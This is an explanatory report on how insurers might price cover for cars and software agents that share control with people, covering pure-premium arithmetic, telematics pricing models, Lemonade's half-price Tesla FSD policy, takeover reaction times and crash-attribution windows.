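# Pricing insurance for AI systems that share or hand over control with people

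## What an insurer prices when a person and a machine share control

Some AI systems control a task only part of the time. A car may drive itself along a motorway until the driver takes back the wheel. A software agent, a program that acts on its own to do a job, works until a person has to approve a step or finish the work. An insurer covering such a system has to set a price without knowing who will be in control when something goes wrong. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from cars. Car insurers have decades of claims, and some already base prices on telematics, the data on use and driving behaviour recorded by a vehicle, plug-in device or phone.

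A crash in China's Anhui province shows the difficulty. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway, with its assisted-driving function controlling speed and lane position. Roadworks had closed part of the road and diverted traffic into the opposite lane. According to the company's account, relayed in Shen's *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*, the car detected an obstacle, began to slow and issued an alert, then the driver took over, braked and steered, and the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h. Three students died. The log published by Carscoops puts the warning at 10:44:24 p.m. and the takeover one second later. Reports differ slightly on the time of impact. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* puts it three seconds after the takeover, while TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three*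 (2025) puts it no more than three seconds after the warning.

In the Xiaomi SU7 crash, the driver had control at the moment of impact, but the software had been steering a few seconds earlier. It had set the car's speed and warned of the barrier late. TechNode compared those few seconds with the US road safety agency's average response time of 2.3 seconds to an urgent alert, and with Chinese government guidelines that suggest at least ten seconds between a warning and a takeover. The driver's conduct also matters. The car had issued earlier alerts because the driver apparently was not holding the wheel, according to *Xiaomi shares fall after reports of deadly SU7 car crash* (Lew, 2025). Nearly all of this account comes from Xiaomi, which had an interest in how the crash was reported.

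The pattern is common enough in China that the country's top court has addressed it. In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued guidance under which victims can claim from the driver and the maker together when a vehicle defect and a driver's fault combine to cause harm (刘, 2026, *“临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台*). The fact that the driver's hands were on the wheel at impact therefore does not settle who bears the loss.

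An insurer that charges one annual rate per car would record this crash as one claim, for one car, in one year. That record is accurate but nearly useless for pricing the next SU7, because it puts an owner who never switches the function on in the same class as one who uses it on every motorway trip. Insurers' pricing models have also been slow to reflect a car's technology. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Automated Vehicles and the Insurance Industry* (2018) reports a test of one insurer's real pricing model, which treated the individual driver as the main source of accident costs. Under the test's assumptions, a new car model that halved losses earned a discount of only 8% after four years. The paper adds that insurers often could not tell which cars had the technology. The 8% figure dates from 2018 and depends on how many such cars are on the road, but a pricing model still attributes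 the technology's effect on losses to the driver if its data don't record the technology.

A flat rate per AI system has the same defect. A company that lets an agent send payments unattended would pay the same premium as one that uses the same software but checks each payment first.

### Pure premium and its parts

Exposure is the amount of activity that can produce a loss, and its unit varies by type of insurance. In *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook for trainee actuaries, Werner and Modlin (2016) give the unit for home insurance as one house insured for one year, and the usual unit for US workers' compensation as each hundred dollars of annual payroll. Car insurers have traditionally counted car-years. For shared control, a smaller unit such as a mile driven or an action taken works better, because the kind of control can change during a car-year but usually stays the same within a mile.

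Claim frequency is the number of claims per unit of exposure, and severity is the average cost of a claim. Multiplied together with exposure, they give the pure premium, which is the expected cost of claims before any expenses or margin:

pure premium = exposure × claim frequency × severity

Suppose 100 cars produce 5 claims in a year and each claim costs $6,000. Frequency is 5 ÷ 100 = 0.05 claims per car-year. One car insured for one year has a pure premium of 1 × 0.05 × $6,000 = $300. Werner and Modlin always state the pure premium per unit of exposure, so they would quote $300 per car. A fleet of ten such cars has an expected claims cost of $3,000 a year.

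The customer pays more than the expected claims, because the insurer adds the cost of handling claims (lawyers, claims staff), the cost of selling and running the policy (brokers' commissions, advertising, offices, taxes and licence fees), and a profit on the capital it holds in case premiums fall short. In Werner and Modlin's example, the pure premium is $150 and the average premium is $200, so claims take 75 cents of each premium dollar. At that ratio, a car with $300 in expected claims would cost $400 to insure. Most of the added costs have little to do with who was driving, but claim handling probably does, since somebody has to obtain the vehicle's records and work out who was in control.

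Frequency and severity need separate estimates because a machine can change one without the other. Otuteye, Rousseau and colleagues (2023) built a pricing model for robotaxis this way in *Projection of On-Road Liability Losses for Autonomous Driving*. To estimate the number of injury claims, they divide miles driven by the average miles between collisions, then multiply by the share of collisions in which the vehicle bears some of the blame and by the chance that such a claim involves an injury. With invented figures, 10 million miles at one collision per 500,000 miles gives 20 collisions. If the vehicle bears some of the blame in 40% of them, and a quarter of those lead to an injury claim, the insurer should expect two injury claims. To estimate severity, they adjust the cost of ordinary commercial vehicle claims for several factors, including the square of the ratio of average speeds. A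 robotaxi fleet that averages 20 mph where commercial vehicles average 30 mph would get a factor of (20 ÷ 30)², or about 0.44. Driver assistance used mainly on motorways would probably raise severity, even if it made crashes rarer.

Once each kind of control has its own loss rate, an insurer can compare them using the rate ratio, which is one loss rate divided by the other. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's driverless robotaxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years, a rate ratio of 0.32. If the same ratio held for claims cost, the $300 for human driving would fall to $96 for the same miles driven by the machine. It may not hold, because the study counted crashes, not dollars. The study also covered only cars that never give the wheel to a passenger, so it has no data on what happens when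 control changes hands.

### Levels, modes and handoffs

The car industry describes shared control with a scale maintained by SAE International, an engineering standards body. The scale runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation), and three of its levels matter for pricing.

At Level 2, or partial driving automation, the system steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver must keep watching the road. Such a system is often called driver assistance, as it is here, although on the SAE scale that term means Level 1, where the system either steers or controls speed. According to *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, the driver has to be ready to take control "with or without warning". The SU7 was a Level 2 car, so its alert was a hazard warning to a driver who should already have been looking at the road.

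At Level 3, the system does the whole driving task within set conditions and nobody needs to watch, but the driver must respond when the system issues a takeover request. At Level 4, the system also does the whole task within set conditions, but it must handle the situation even if nobody responds, which makes driverless taxis possible. Levels 3 and above count as automated driving.

Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an automation level belongs to whichever feature is engaged at a given moment, so an insurer cannot simply assign a level to a car and price it accordingly. For example, BMW Group's *Road to autonomous driving* announced that the BMW 7 Series combined Level 2 and Level 3 systems, and that in Level 3 the driver had to be ready to resume control within a few seconds when prompted, for instance at roadworks.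 The Level 3 system worked only on motorways and only up to 60 km/h, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). On one commute, the owner could drive by hand, supervise the car on a fast stretch and stop watching in a traffic jam, so a premium for "a Level 3 car" would have been wrong for most of those miles.

BMW has since decided to drop the system. S&P Global (2026) reported that BMW's research chief saw too little demand to make Level 3 profitable, and that Mercedes-Benz was expected to withdraw its own version from two models. At least for these makers' customers, the more pressing pricing problem for now is therefore private cars that the driver must supervise the whole time. The levels also apply only to driving, so other kinds of AI system need more general terms.

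A mode is a state of operation defined by who is acting and who has the duty to watch or step in. SAE International defines a person's role by what the system's design expects, regardless of what the person actually does, so a driver who stops watching the road under Level 1 cruise control is still the driver. The same is true of an SU7 driver with hands off the wheel. Inattention raises the loss rate of the car's current mode without changing the mode, so an insurer who prices Level 2 miles is pricing people's actual attention as well as the software.

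A handoff is a transfer of control between a person and a machine, in either direction, including the short period it takes. Some handoffs are routine, as when a car leaves the motorway for a side road, and some are emergencies. NAMIC's *Statement of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies* (2020), which a US insurers' trade body submitted to Congress, said the handoff is widely regarded as the most dangerous situation in vehicles that share control with a driver. The paper attached to it explained that people who have turned to something else cannot reasonably resume control at once, but a system that takes too long to give control back is also impracticable. NAMIC gave no loss figures for handoffs, so its statement is better read as a reason to measure their risk.

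A software agent can act alone within its permissions, act while a person watches, or prepare an action and wait for a person to approve it. A handoff happens when the agent stops for approval or passes unfinished work to a person, and again when the person gives the task back.

### The three unknowns

With modes and handoffs defined, an insurer can write the expected claims cost of a car with two modes as a sum:

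expected claims cost = (miles driven by the person × loss per mile) + (miles driven by the machine × loss per mile) + (number of handoffs × extra loss per handoff)

Loss per mile is frequency times severity, and each control mode has its own frequency and severity. An insurer has to estimate the loss rate in each mode, the extra loss around handoffs, and how much each mode is used.

The loss rates are hard to estimate because crashes are rare. NAMIC put the average for human drivers in 2017 at 500,000 miles between crashes, or one crash every 50 years for a car driven 10,000 miles a year. At that pace, an insurer can't estimate two separate rates from one customer's record, so it has to rely on broader data. Actuaries call the weight that the customer's own record should get its credibility.

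The extra loss around handoffs is the loss above what the same miles would have cost without a change of control. Machines tend to give up control where the road is already difficult, and the SU7 hit its barrier at night, in roadworks, with traffic diverted into the opposite lane. Some drivers would have crashed there even if they had been steering all along. An insurer that attributed every such crash to the handoff would overprice handoffs and underprice driving through roadworks. The insurer also has to choose an attribution window, the time after a system switches off during which a loss still counts against the system.

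A vehicle can log which system is in use, but the log does not always reach the people who need it. The Machine Record's *An automated-driving test vehicle standing in a queue in the Furttal* describes a Swiss test vehicle that another vehicle hit from behind in February 2026. The Swiss roads office's overview of events in the trial, released that November, does not state whether the vehicle was in automated mode, although this was an official trial with a safety driver on board.

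Total claims cannot replace the missing pieces. Three imaginary fleets each have 100 cars, and each car travels 10,000 miles a year. The machine drives half the miles, and every claim costs $6,000.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per million miles, person driving | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Claims per million miles, machine driving | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Extra claims per year from handoffs | 0 | 1 | 1 |
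| Total claims this year | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Pure premium per car this year | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Total claims if the machine drives 80% of miles | 5 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| Pure premium per car at 80% | $300 | $192 | $336 |

All three fleets have the same five claims and the same $300 this year. If their drivers later use the machine for 80% of their miles and the number of handoffs stays the same, an insurer that still bases its price on $300 will overcharge Fleet B by more than half and lose money on Fleet C. If Fleet B's handoffs also double, its figure will be $252 instead of $192. These calculations assume that each mode's loss rate stays the same as people use the machine on new roads, which is optimistic because people usually give the machine the easy miles first.

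## How car insurance is priced by distance and driving behaviour

To price each mode separately, an insurer has to know how many miles a customer drives in each. Car insurers already record some customers' miles and charge by them, which they call usage-based insurance. Pérez-Marín and Guillen describe two forms of it in *Semi-autonomous vehicles*. Under pay-as-you-drive insurance, the premium depends on the distance driven. Under pay-how-you-drive insurance, it also depends on factors such as speed, sudden braking, time of day and type of road.

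Lemonade, a US insurer, prices by distance in some states and by driving behaviour in others. According to NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026*, customers in Arizona, Washington and Oregon pay a base rate plus a few cents for each mile they drove that month. In seven other states, including California and Texas, Lemonade adjusts the premium at renewal based on driving behaviour. A customer in Arizona who drives less therefore pays less within weeks, while a customer in Texas who brakes more gently has to wait until renewal for the premium to change.

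### From a recorded trip to a price

A plug-in device, a phone app or the car's own data connection records each trip, typically logging time, position and speed about once a second. Phones are cheap, but the insurer has to work out whether the customer was the driver or a passenger.

The insurer then reduces the log to a few numbers, called features. It adds up the distances between successive positions to get the length of the trip, and uses the recorded times to calculate the share of distance driven at night. It matches the positions to a digital map to find the type of road and the speed limit, then calculates the share of distance the customer drove above the limit. It records hard braking when the car's speed drops by at least a chosen threshold, such as 11 km/h within one second. A lower threshold would also pick up ordinary stops at traffic lights.

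Next comes a model of how many claims to expect. The usual starting point is:

expected claims = miles × exp(b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + ...)

Here "miles" is the exposure, the distance the customer drives in the period. Each x is a feature, such as x1 for the share of miles driven at night. Each b is a coefficient that the insurer estimates from past claims, and b1 measures how strongly x1 raises or lowers the claim rate. The exponential function, exp, is always positive, so the model can't predict a negative number of claims. The baseline is b0, and exp(b0) is the predicted number of claims per mile for a driver whose features are all zero.

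In an invented example, b0 is −12.2, which gives a baseline of about 5 claims per million miles. A customer drives 10,000 miles a year, 20% of them at night (x1 = 0.2, b1 = 1), and brakes hard three times per 100 miles (x2 = 3, b2 = 0.05). The sum in brackets is −12.2 + 0.2 + 0.15 = −11.85, and 10,000 × exp(−11.85) gives 0.071 expected claims a year. At $6,000 a claim, the pure premium is about $428, compared with $302 for the same distance with no night driving or hard braking. If claims take 75 cents of each premium dollar, as in Werner and Modlin's example, the customer pays about $571.

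The model assumes that the number of claims follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare, independent events. If the expected number is λ, the chance of exactly k claims is λ^k × exp(−λ) ÷ k!. For this customer, the chance of a year without a claim is 93%, and the chance of two or more is about 0.2%. The insurer estimates the coefficients by finding the values that make the observed claims most probable. This requires data from thousands of customers, since most have no claims.

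People who follow too closely or look up too late brake hard more often, and those habits cause the crashes. A positive coefficient on hard braking therefore doesn't mean that braking causes crashes. Hard braking is useful for setting prices only while it reflects the habits of the person the insurer is charging.

### What driving data adds

In *Unravelling the Predictive Power of Telematics Data in Car Insurance Pricing*, Verbelen, Antonio and Claeskens (2018) tested how much recorded driving data improves the prediction of claims. They used data from a Belgian policy for young drivers, covering roughly 300 million kilometres and about 1,500 claims, or one claim per 200,000 km. They split each customer's distance by type of road, time of day, and weekday or weekend, then compared models with and without this information. Models with the driving data predicted claims better than a model that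 used only what customers declare about themselves and their cars. Once a model included how much, where and when a person drove, adding gender didn't usefully improve its predictions.

Pérez-Marín and Guillen got the same result for gender in Spain. They studied 9,557 drivers aged 18 to 35 who held a pay-how-you-drive policy throughout 2010. These drivers averaged 13,031 km, 26% of it on urban roads and 8.9% above the speed limit, and 0.10 at-fault claims each. The study's coefficients imply that a driver with twice the urban share has about 38% more claims, and that a 30-year-old has about 43% fewer than a 20-year-old with the same habits. Doubling the share of distance driven above the limit raises claims by only about 5%, and that effect was on the edge of statistical significance.

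They nevertheless conclude that eliminating speeding could cut claims by half. This matters for machine driving, since software can be programmed never to exceed the limit, but the estimate looks fragile. With their coefficient, an average driver who cuts speeding from 8.9% of distance to 1% has about 15% fewer claims. The rest of the reduction comes from the last percentage point. The model uses the logarithm of the speeding share, which falls steeply as the share nears zero, and they added 0.001 to every share so that the logarithm would exist for people who never sped. If they had added 0.1 instead and the coefficient stayed the same, the total reduction would be about 28%. At most 0.34% of the sample, some 32 drivers, never exceeded the limit, so the data are a poor guide to the claims of a vehicle that never speeds.

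The formula above makes claims proportional to miles, so a customer who drives twice as far has twice the expected claims. Pérez-Marín and Guillen instead raised distance to a power and estimated that power from the data. A power of 1 would mean claims are proportional to distance. They estimated 0.38, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.50, so a person who drives twice as far has only about 30% more expected claims.

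If distance alone explained why people who drive a lot make fewer claims per mile, charging a fixed number of cents per mile would overcharge them. But they probably also have more practice and cover more of their distance on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. *A Longitudinal Analysis of the Impact of Distance Driven on the Probability of Car Accidents* (Boucher and Turcotte, 2020) accounted for such differences by giving each customer of a large Canadian insurer a personal baseline and estimating the effect of distance from changes in the same person's mileage over time. Measured this way, claims rose roughly in proportion to distance.

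The two findings apply to different pricing questions. An insurer quoting for two different drivers should not charge the one who drives 20,000 miles twice as much as the one who drives 10,000. An insurer pricing an existing customer's next 1,000 miles should charge for them roughly in full. A driver who buys driver assistance and then makes longer trips is the second case, so the insurer should charge for the extra miles in full, at the rate for the mode in use. A base rate plus a per-mile rate is a fair compromise, because doubling the distance less than doubles the bill, while each extra mile still costs the same.

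Newer work scores single trips. In *Assessing Driving Risk Through Unsupervised Detection of Anomalies in Telematics Time Series Data*, Chan, Badescu and Lin (2025) fitted a model to the second-by-second record of each trip and measured how far the trip departed from normal driving, either for that person or for drivers in general. This removes the need to pick a threshold for hard braking. It would also suit a car that passes control between a person and an automated system, because the insurer could score the driving before and after a handoff separately. Trip scores still have to predict claims before insurers can use them to set prices, and few trips end in a claim.

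Insurers can update a price quickly once they have driving data. Pérez-Marín and Guillen cite a 2017 study by Baecke and Bocca in which three months of data were enough for the best predictions. An insurer could therefore start a new customer on an average price and adjust it within the first year.

### Drivers who volunteer

Almost everyone in these datasets opted in. The Spanish policy was optional and offered only to young drivers, and Lemonade gives customers a discount for sharing their driving data. People who know they drive carefully have more reason to accept such offers.

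Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers. Half are careful and make 4 claims per 100 people a year, and half are careless and make 8. Tracking doesn't change how anyone drives. If 80% of the careful customers and 20% of the careless ones sign up for tracking, the tracked group has 500 people and 24 claims, or 4.8 per 100. The untracked group has 500 people and 36 claims, or 7.2 per 100. The tracked group's claim rate is a third lower only because careful customers were more likely to sign up.

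Real programmes combine this sorting with a change in behaviour. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a voluntary monitoring programme at a large US car insurer. They found that safer drivers tended to opt in, and that those who did became a further 30% safer while the insurer was monitoring them. Tracked drivers' claims therefore cost less than the same drivers' claims would without tracking, and the difference is even larger when they are compared with everyone else's.

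Self-selection does little harm when an insurer prices a group as it finds it. If tracked customers have lower claims costs, the insurer can charge them less, whatever the reason. The problem arises when the insurer credits the saving to one cause and expects that cause to produce the same saving for other customers. Owners who pay for Tesla's software, keep it switched on and buy a policy that rewards its use have selected themselves at three separate steps. If they make few claims, part of the reason may be the owners themselves, not the software.

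### Half price when the software drives

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system, despite its name. In January 2026 Lemonade launched Autonomous Car, a policy that charges about half the usual per-mile rate while FSD is on. Sales began in Arizona on 26 January and in Oregon a month later. Indiana and Colorado followed in June and Tennessee in August, according to Basenor's *Lemonade's 50% FSD Insurance Discount Reaches Tennessee*. Missouri was added in September, according to CollisionWeek's *Lemonade Launches Both Car and Autonomous Car Insurance in Missouri* (2026). In November, Lemonade still reported a total of six states.

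With the customer's permission, Lemonade reads the car's records through Tesla's Fleet API, a data connection for outside companies, to sort the miles into FSD and manual. Claims Journal reported at the launch that Lemonade's risk models also account for the installed software version and the precision of the car's sensors. Cover is the same in both modes, so Lemonade can pay a claim without first deciding whether the person or the software was driving. It still has to decide that later to check whether half price was right for FSD miles.

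The bill works like this:

bill = base rate + per-mile rate × (manual miles + ½ × engaged miles)

At a hypothetical base rate of $60 a month plus 6 cents a mile, a customer who manually drives 1,000 miles in a month pays $120. If FSD drives 600 of those miles at half price, the manual miles cost $24, the FSD miles cost $18, and the bill falls to $102, a saving of 15%. The discount doesn't apply to the base rate (IBTimes UK, *Tesla Drivers Get 50% Insurance Cut*), so even a customer who used FSD for every mile would pay $90, a saving of 25%.

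Some customers come close to that. In March, Lemonade co-founder Shai Wininger said that half of the company's FSD users have the software driving 90–100% of the time (Tesla North, *50% of Tesla FSD Users on Lemonade Insurance are Now Fully Autonomous*, 2026). In the example, such a customer would pay between $90 and $93. This usage also makes the discount harder to measure. Someone who drives 50 miles a month by hand gives Lemonade almost no manual record to compare with their FSD record, so it has to use other people's driving for the comparison.

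Lemonade bases its 50% discount on Tesla's own safety figures, which critics dispute. At launch it cited 52% fewer crashes with FSD overall, 14% fewer on highways and 63% fewer elsewhere. The overall figure is close to the discount, but the other two suggest that a single discount for all roads is too crude. A customer who uses FSD only on highways gets half price for miles where Tesla's figures support a 14% cut. If 6 cents a mile was the right price for driving those miles by hand, the price with FSD on should be about 5.2 cents. Lemonade would charge 3 cents, leaving it about $13 short each month on a customer who drives 600 such miles.

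Lemonade's later post, *Every mile your Tesla drives itself is twice as safe*, cites sevenfold reductions in both major and minor collisions. Taken at face value, a sevenfold reduction would justify a discount of about 86%, but the discount was still 50%. Lemonade seems to treat the numbers as a reason for a large round discount while leaving itself a margin for error, which is sensible because they come from Tesla. In October, Lemonade (2026) extended the policy to Teslas with earlier hardware, which run a lighter version of FSD. Kavout's *Is Lemonade's Autonomous Car Insurance a Game Changer for LMND* gives the discount for those cars as 30%.

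Lemonade has given two accounts of what its discount rewards. A slide in its *Insuring Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a presentation to US state legislators who work on insurance, starts from the idea that autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers and that Tesla offers a self-driving mode. In remarks reported in Electrek's *Lemonade launches Tesla FSD insurance with 50% discount*, Wininger more carefully described the 50% as the improvement Lemonade expects in a driver who uses the technology, not a measure of how the technology performs driving alone. This account is better for pricing, because the discount could be right for attentive owners and far too generous for owners who have become inattentive.

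Tesla also sells insurance, with a much smaller discount than Lemonade's. Electrek reports that Tesla Insurance takes up to 10% off certain coverages, with the full discount going to customers who use FSD for at least half their miles. A customer who uses FSD for 50% of their miles therefore gets the same discount as one who uses it for 100%. On the invented $120 bill, 10% off everything would save $12, but if the eligible coverages made up only 70% of the bill, the saving would be $8.40. Tesla knows more about FSD than any outside insurer does, and it publishes the statistics Lemonade relies on. Its smaller discount is therefore a reason for caution, although the two prices are hard to compare because each company starts from a different base.

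Tesla Insurance also has a pay-how-you-drive element, the Safety Score, which covers hard braking, aggressive turning, close following and late-night driving. The premium can change monthly with the customer's 30-day average. Tesla weights that average by the miles driven with its automation off, so the software's driving mostly doesn't count towards the person's score.

Lemonade's half-price rate also gives owners a reason to switch FSD on for roads where they would otherwise have driven themselves. Ordinary pay-as-you-drive insurance encourages people to drive less, and Pérez-Marín and Guillen cite a Dutch study which estimated that its general adoption would cut crashes by more than 5%. Lemonade's discount benefits everyone if FSD is safer than the driver on those roads, but otherwise it pays people to move miles into the worse mode, as with Fleet C in the earlier table.

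Claims will eventually show whether the discount was right, but Lemonade has not published a figure yet. The highlights of its third-quarter results, published on 5 November 2026, report that car premiums grew 63% in a year but give no loss figure for engaged miles. *Lemonade posts premium growth but still losing money* (Cueto, 2026) reports that the company's gross loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to claims before reinsurance, was rising that quarter. That ratio covers pets, homes and renters as well as cars, so it is not evidence for or against the FSD price.

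*Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado* (Recamara, 2026) cites an average premium of about $4,149 a year for Teslas against $2,513 for all cars, a gap that comes mainly from expensive repairs. A damaged Tesla needs the same parts and sensor recalibration whether a person or the software was steering. Halving the number of crashes would halve the pure premium only if the remaining crashes cost as much on average as before, and Tesla's crash counts don't measure cost.

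### What carries over to shared control

Most of the machinery carries over. The car can already log who is driving from second to second, miles still work as the measure of exposure, and the claim-count model only needs to run twice:

expected claims = manual miles × exp(manual terms) + engaged miles × exp(engaged terms)

Pérez-Marín and Guillen describe a 2017 model by Sheehan and colleagues that estimated claims for a Level 3 car, first with the driver in control and then with the vehicle in control. Expected losses with the vehicle in control were a tenth of those with the driver in control. The size of that gap depends heavily on the model's assumption that automation removes driver error, so the method of estimating losses separately for each mode is more useful than the figure it produced.

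The features carry over less well to automated driving. Hard braking in manual mode is evidence of how the customer drives, but when the car drives itself, a braking score measures the software. Two owners with the same software on the same road should get nearly the same score. Charging one of them more because the car brakes sharply would penalise that owner for Tesla's programming. If their scores with the system engaged differ, the likely reasons are their roads and software versions, both of which an insurer can price directly.

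In engaged mode, the driver supervises the car. The useful features for pricing are probably how often the car tells the driver to pay attention, how quickly the driver responds, and how often the driver takes over before the car asks. The SU7 in Anhui had issued attention warnings before its crash. None of the telematics studies above tested these features against claims, so an insurer would have to guess their coefficients.

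The seconds after a driver takes over from the software don't fit cleanly into either manual or automated mode. A driver who takes over because the software is heading for a barrier will brake hard, and that may be the right response. An insurer that scores every hard brake in manual mode would count it against the driver, which would give drivers a small financial reason not to take over when they should. The simplest fix is to leave the first few seconds after each takeover out of the braking score, but still count any crash in those seconds when estimating the cost of handoffs.

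## Deciding who was in control when a loss happened

To treat the seconds after a takeover differently, an insurer has to define when that period begins and ends. It also needs a rule for the rest of the trip, because it can't calculate each mode's loss rate until it has assigned every claim to a single mode.

### A list of modes that do not overlap

A usable list of control states puts every second of a trip under exactly one entry. For cars, the list needs four driving modes and three kinds of handoff.

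| Entry | Who is driving | Who must watch or step in |
|---|---|---|
| Manual (Levels 0 and 1) | Person | Person |
| Supervised (Level 2) | Machine | Person, at all times |
| Automated, driver on call (Level 3) | Machine | Person, after a takeover request |
| Driverless (Levels 4 and 5) | Machine | No one in the car |
| Requested handoff | Machine, then person | Person, from the request onwards |
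| Unprompted handoff | Machine, then person | Person |
| Switch back | Person, then machine | Depends on the mode that follows |

The insurer should set rules in advance for unclear cases. Automatic emergency braking during manual driving doesn't change the mode, because the person is still driving. Pressing the accelerator switches off the assistance in some cars and only overrides it briefly in others, so the insurer should record the start of a handoff only if the system then switches off. The insurer should also base its labels on what a system does, whatever its maker calls it. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, has had to correct crash reports in which companies listed Level 2 systems as automated driving, or automated driving systems as Level 2.

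The insurer needs to record the handoff separately from manual and supervised driving. Filing a crash that happens just after a takeover under manual driving counts hazards the software created against the driver, while filing it under supervised driving counts the driver's mistakes against the software.

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance. They analyzed 6,206 of these, excluding turns, lane changes, stops at traffic lights and unclear cases. In 2,031 of the analyzed takeovers, the car was still gaining on the vehicle in front when the assistance switched off. For each of these, they calculated the time to collision, the number of seconds until impact if neither vehicle changed speed. In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases, the shortest time to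 collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. The most dangerous moment therefore often came when the driver was already logged as being in control. This doesn't prove that the handoff caused the danger, since a closing gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect.

The three kinds of handoff carry different risks:

- **Requested handoffs** begin with a takeover request, while the machine is still driving. A system that switches itself off without warning belongs here too, as a request with no notice.
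- **Unprompted handoffs** begin when the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Many are routine, as the large number of takeovers that Wang and Zhou set aside suggests. An insurer should record whether a turn or an exit followed, or the routine ones will hide the cost of the emergencies.
- **Switches back** can go wrong when the driver believes the system is on and it isn't. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which obliges companies to report certain crashes, a system counts as engaged even if the attempt to switch it on failed. The research on takeover times looks mostly at control passing from machine to person, so insurers have little to go on here.

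### How quickly people regain control, and how well they drive

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues that drew largely on simulators. The meta-analysis found an average of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Four manufacturers' reports on 1,143 takeovers in real cars give a shorter average of 1.14 seconds. The people in those cars were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so ordinary customers may well be slower.

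The average time drivers need to take back control is a poor guide to the drivers who crash, because most people respond quickly and a few take very long. Wang and Zhou cite a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers in no particular danger took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Dense traffic also slows the response. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues summarise, younger drivers took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic, while a phone conversation in light traffic added only 0.18 seconds. Older drivers were about as fast in that experiment, but in another, in which drivers had been reading, older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger drivers took 3.61.

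People also respond faster when they get less warning, and usually drive worse afterwards. In a 2013 study by Gold and colleagues, drivers took over in 2.10 seconds on average with five seconds' notice and 2.89 with seven. The researchers still recommended at least seven. Across the experiments that Liang and colleagues compared, the recommended warning ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds and the recommended warning left another 6.00 to deal with the hazard, so a driver needs almost nine seconds after the request.

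A driver who is looking at the road may still take over badly. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) cites work by Agrawal and Peeta in which drivers' awareness of their surroundings had no significant effect on collision risk or on how smoothly they drove after taking over, while mental stress made both worse. A cabin camera that checks where the driver is looking therefore gives an insurer only part of the information it needs.

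Researchers still rely on simulators because simulators let them stage hazards safely. In *When Context Dominates* (2026), each driver faced both pedestrian and crash hazards, and in some trials did a memory task while the simulator drove. Simulator studies can have narrow samples. The 41 people in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) came from one university and had an average age of 23, so an insurer shouldn't assume a 70-year-old policyholder would react the same way.

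Wang and Zhou's real-road figures are more useful for pricing. When the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead, the median conflict resolved 2.1 seconds after the switch-off, and about three quarters resolved within five seconds. In 323 cases that reviewers judged critical and labelled as rapid closing, 40% of drivers came within two seconds of a collision after taking over. Many of the recordings come from volunteers who use openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. These volunteers may be more alert than the average owner.

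Regulators have set a minimum warning time for one kind of Level 3 system, automated lane keeping. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, requires the car to keep driving after it issues a takeover request. If the driver doesn't respond, the car may begin a controlled stop no sooner than ten seconds after the request, except after a severe failure. Any screen the driver is using for something else must switch off as soon as the request appears. Ten seconds is slightly more than the nine that the experiments suggest, but less than the slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study needed. Regulators originally capped these systems at 60 km/h, at which a car covers 167 metres in ten seconds. The amendment recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the cap to 130 km/h, so a car can now cover 361 metres in that time.

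### Five seconds or thirty

The two best-known attribution windows in the US differ by a factor of six. Under NHTSA's order, companies must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it began. For Level 2 cars, this applies only to crashes involving a death, a trip to hospital, an inflated airbag, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Tesla counts a collision against FSD only if the software was on within five seconds of it, according to its *Article 39*, a safety dossier supporting its application for European approval.

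The two windows serve different purposes. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the agency's order as an early-warning mechanism for safety defects. Reading about a few irrelevant crashes does the agency little harm, but missing a defect could be serious. Tesla uses its window to calculate a collision rate, so every irrelevant crash makes the software look worse than it is. By 2021, Tesla had a five-second rule for its older Autopilot system, which it called conservative, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Vehicle Safety Report Q2 2021* (2021). The rule is conservative compared with counting only crashes in which the software is on at impact.

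Critics think Tesla's five-second window is too short. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025) that drivers can take much longer than that to react to an unexpected danger. A June 2026 letter to NHTSA from Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) makes a similar complaint and asks whether the agency has evaluated the window.

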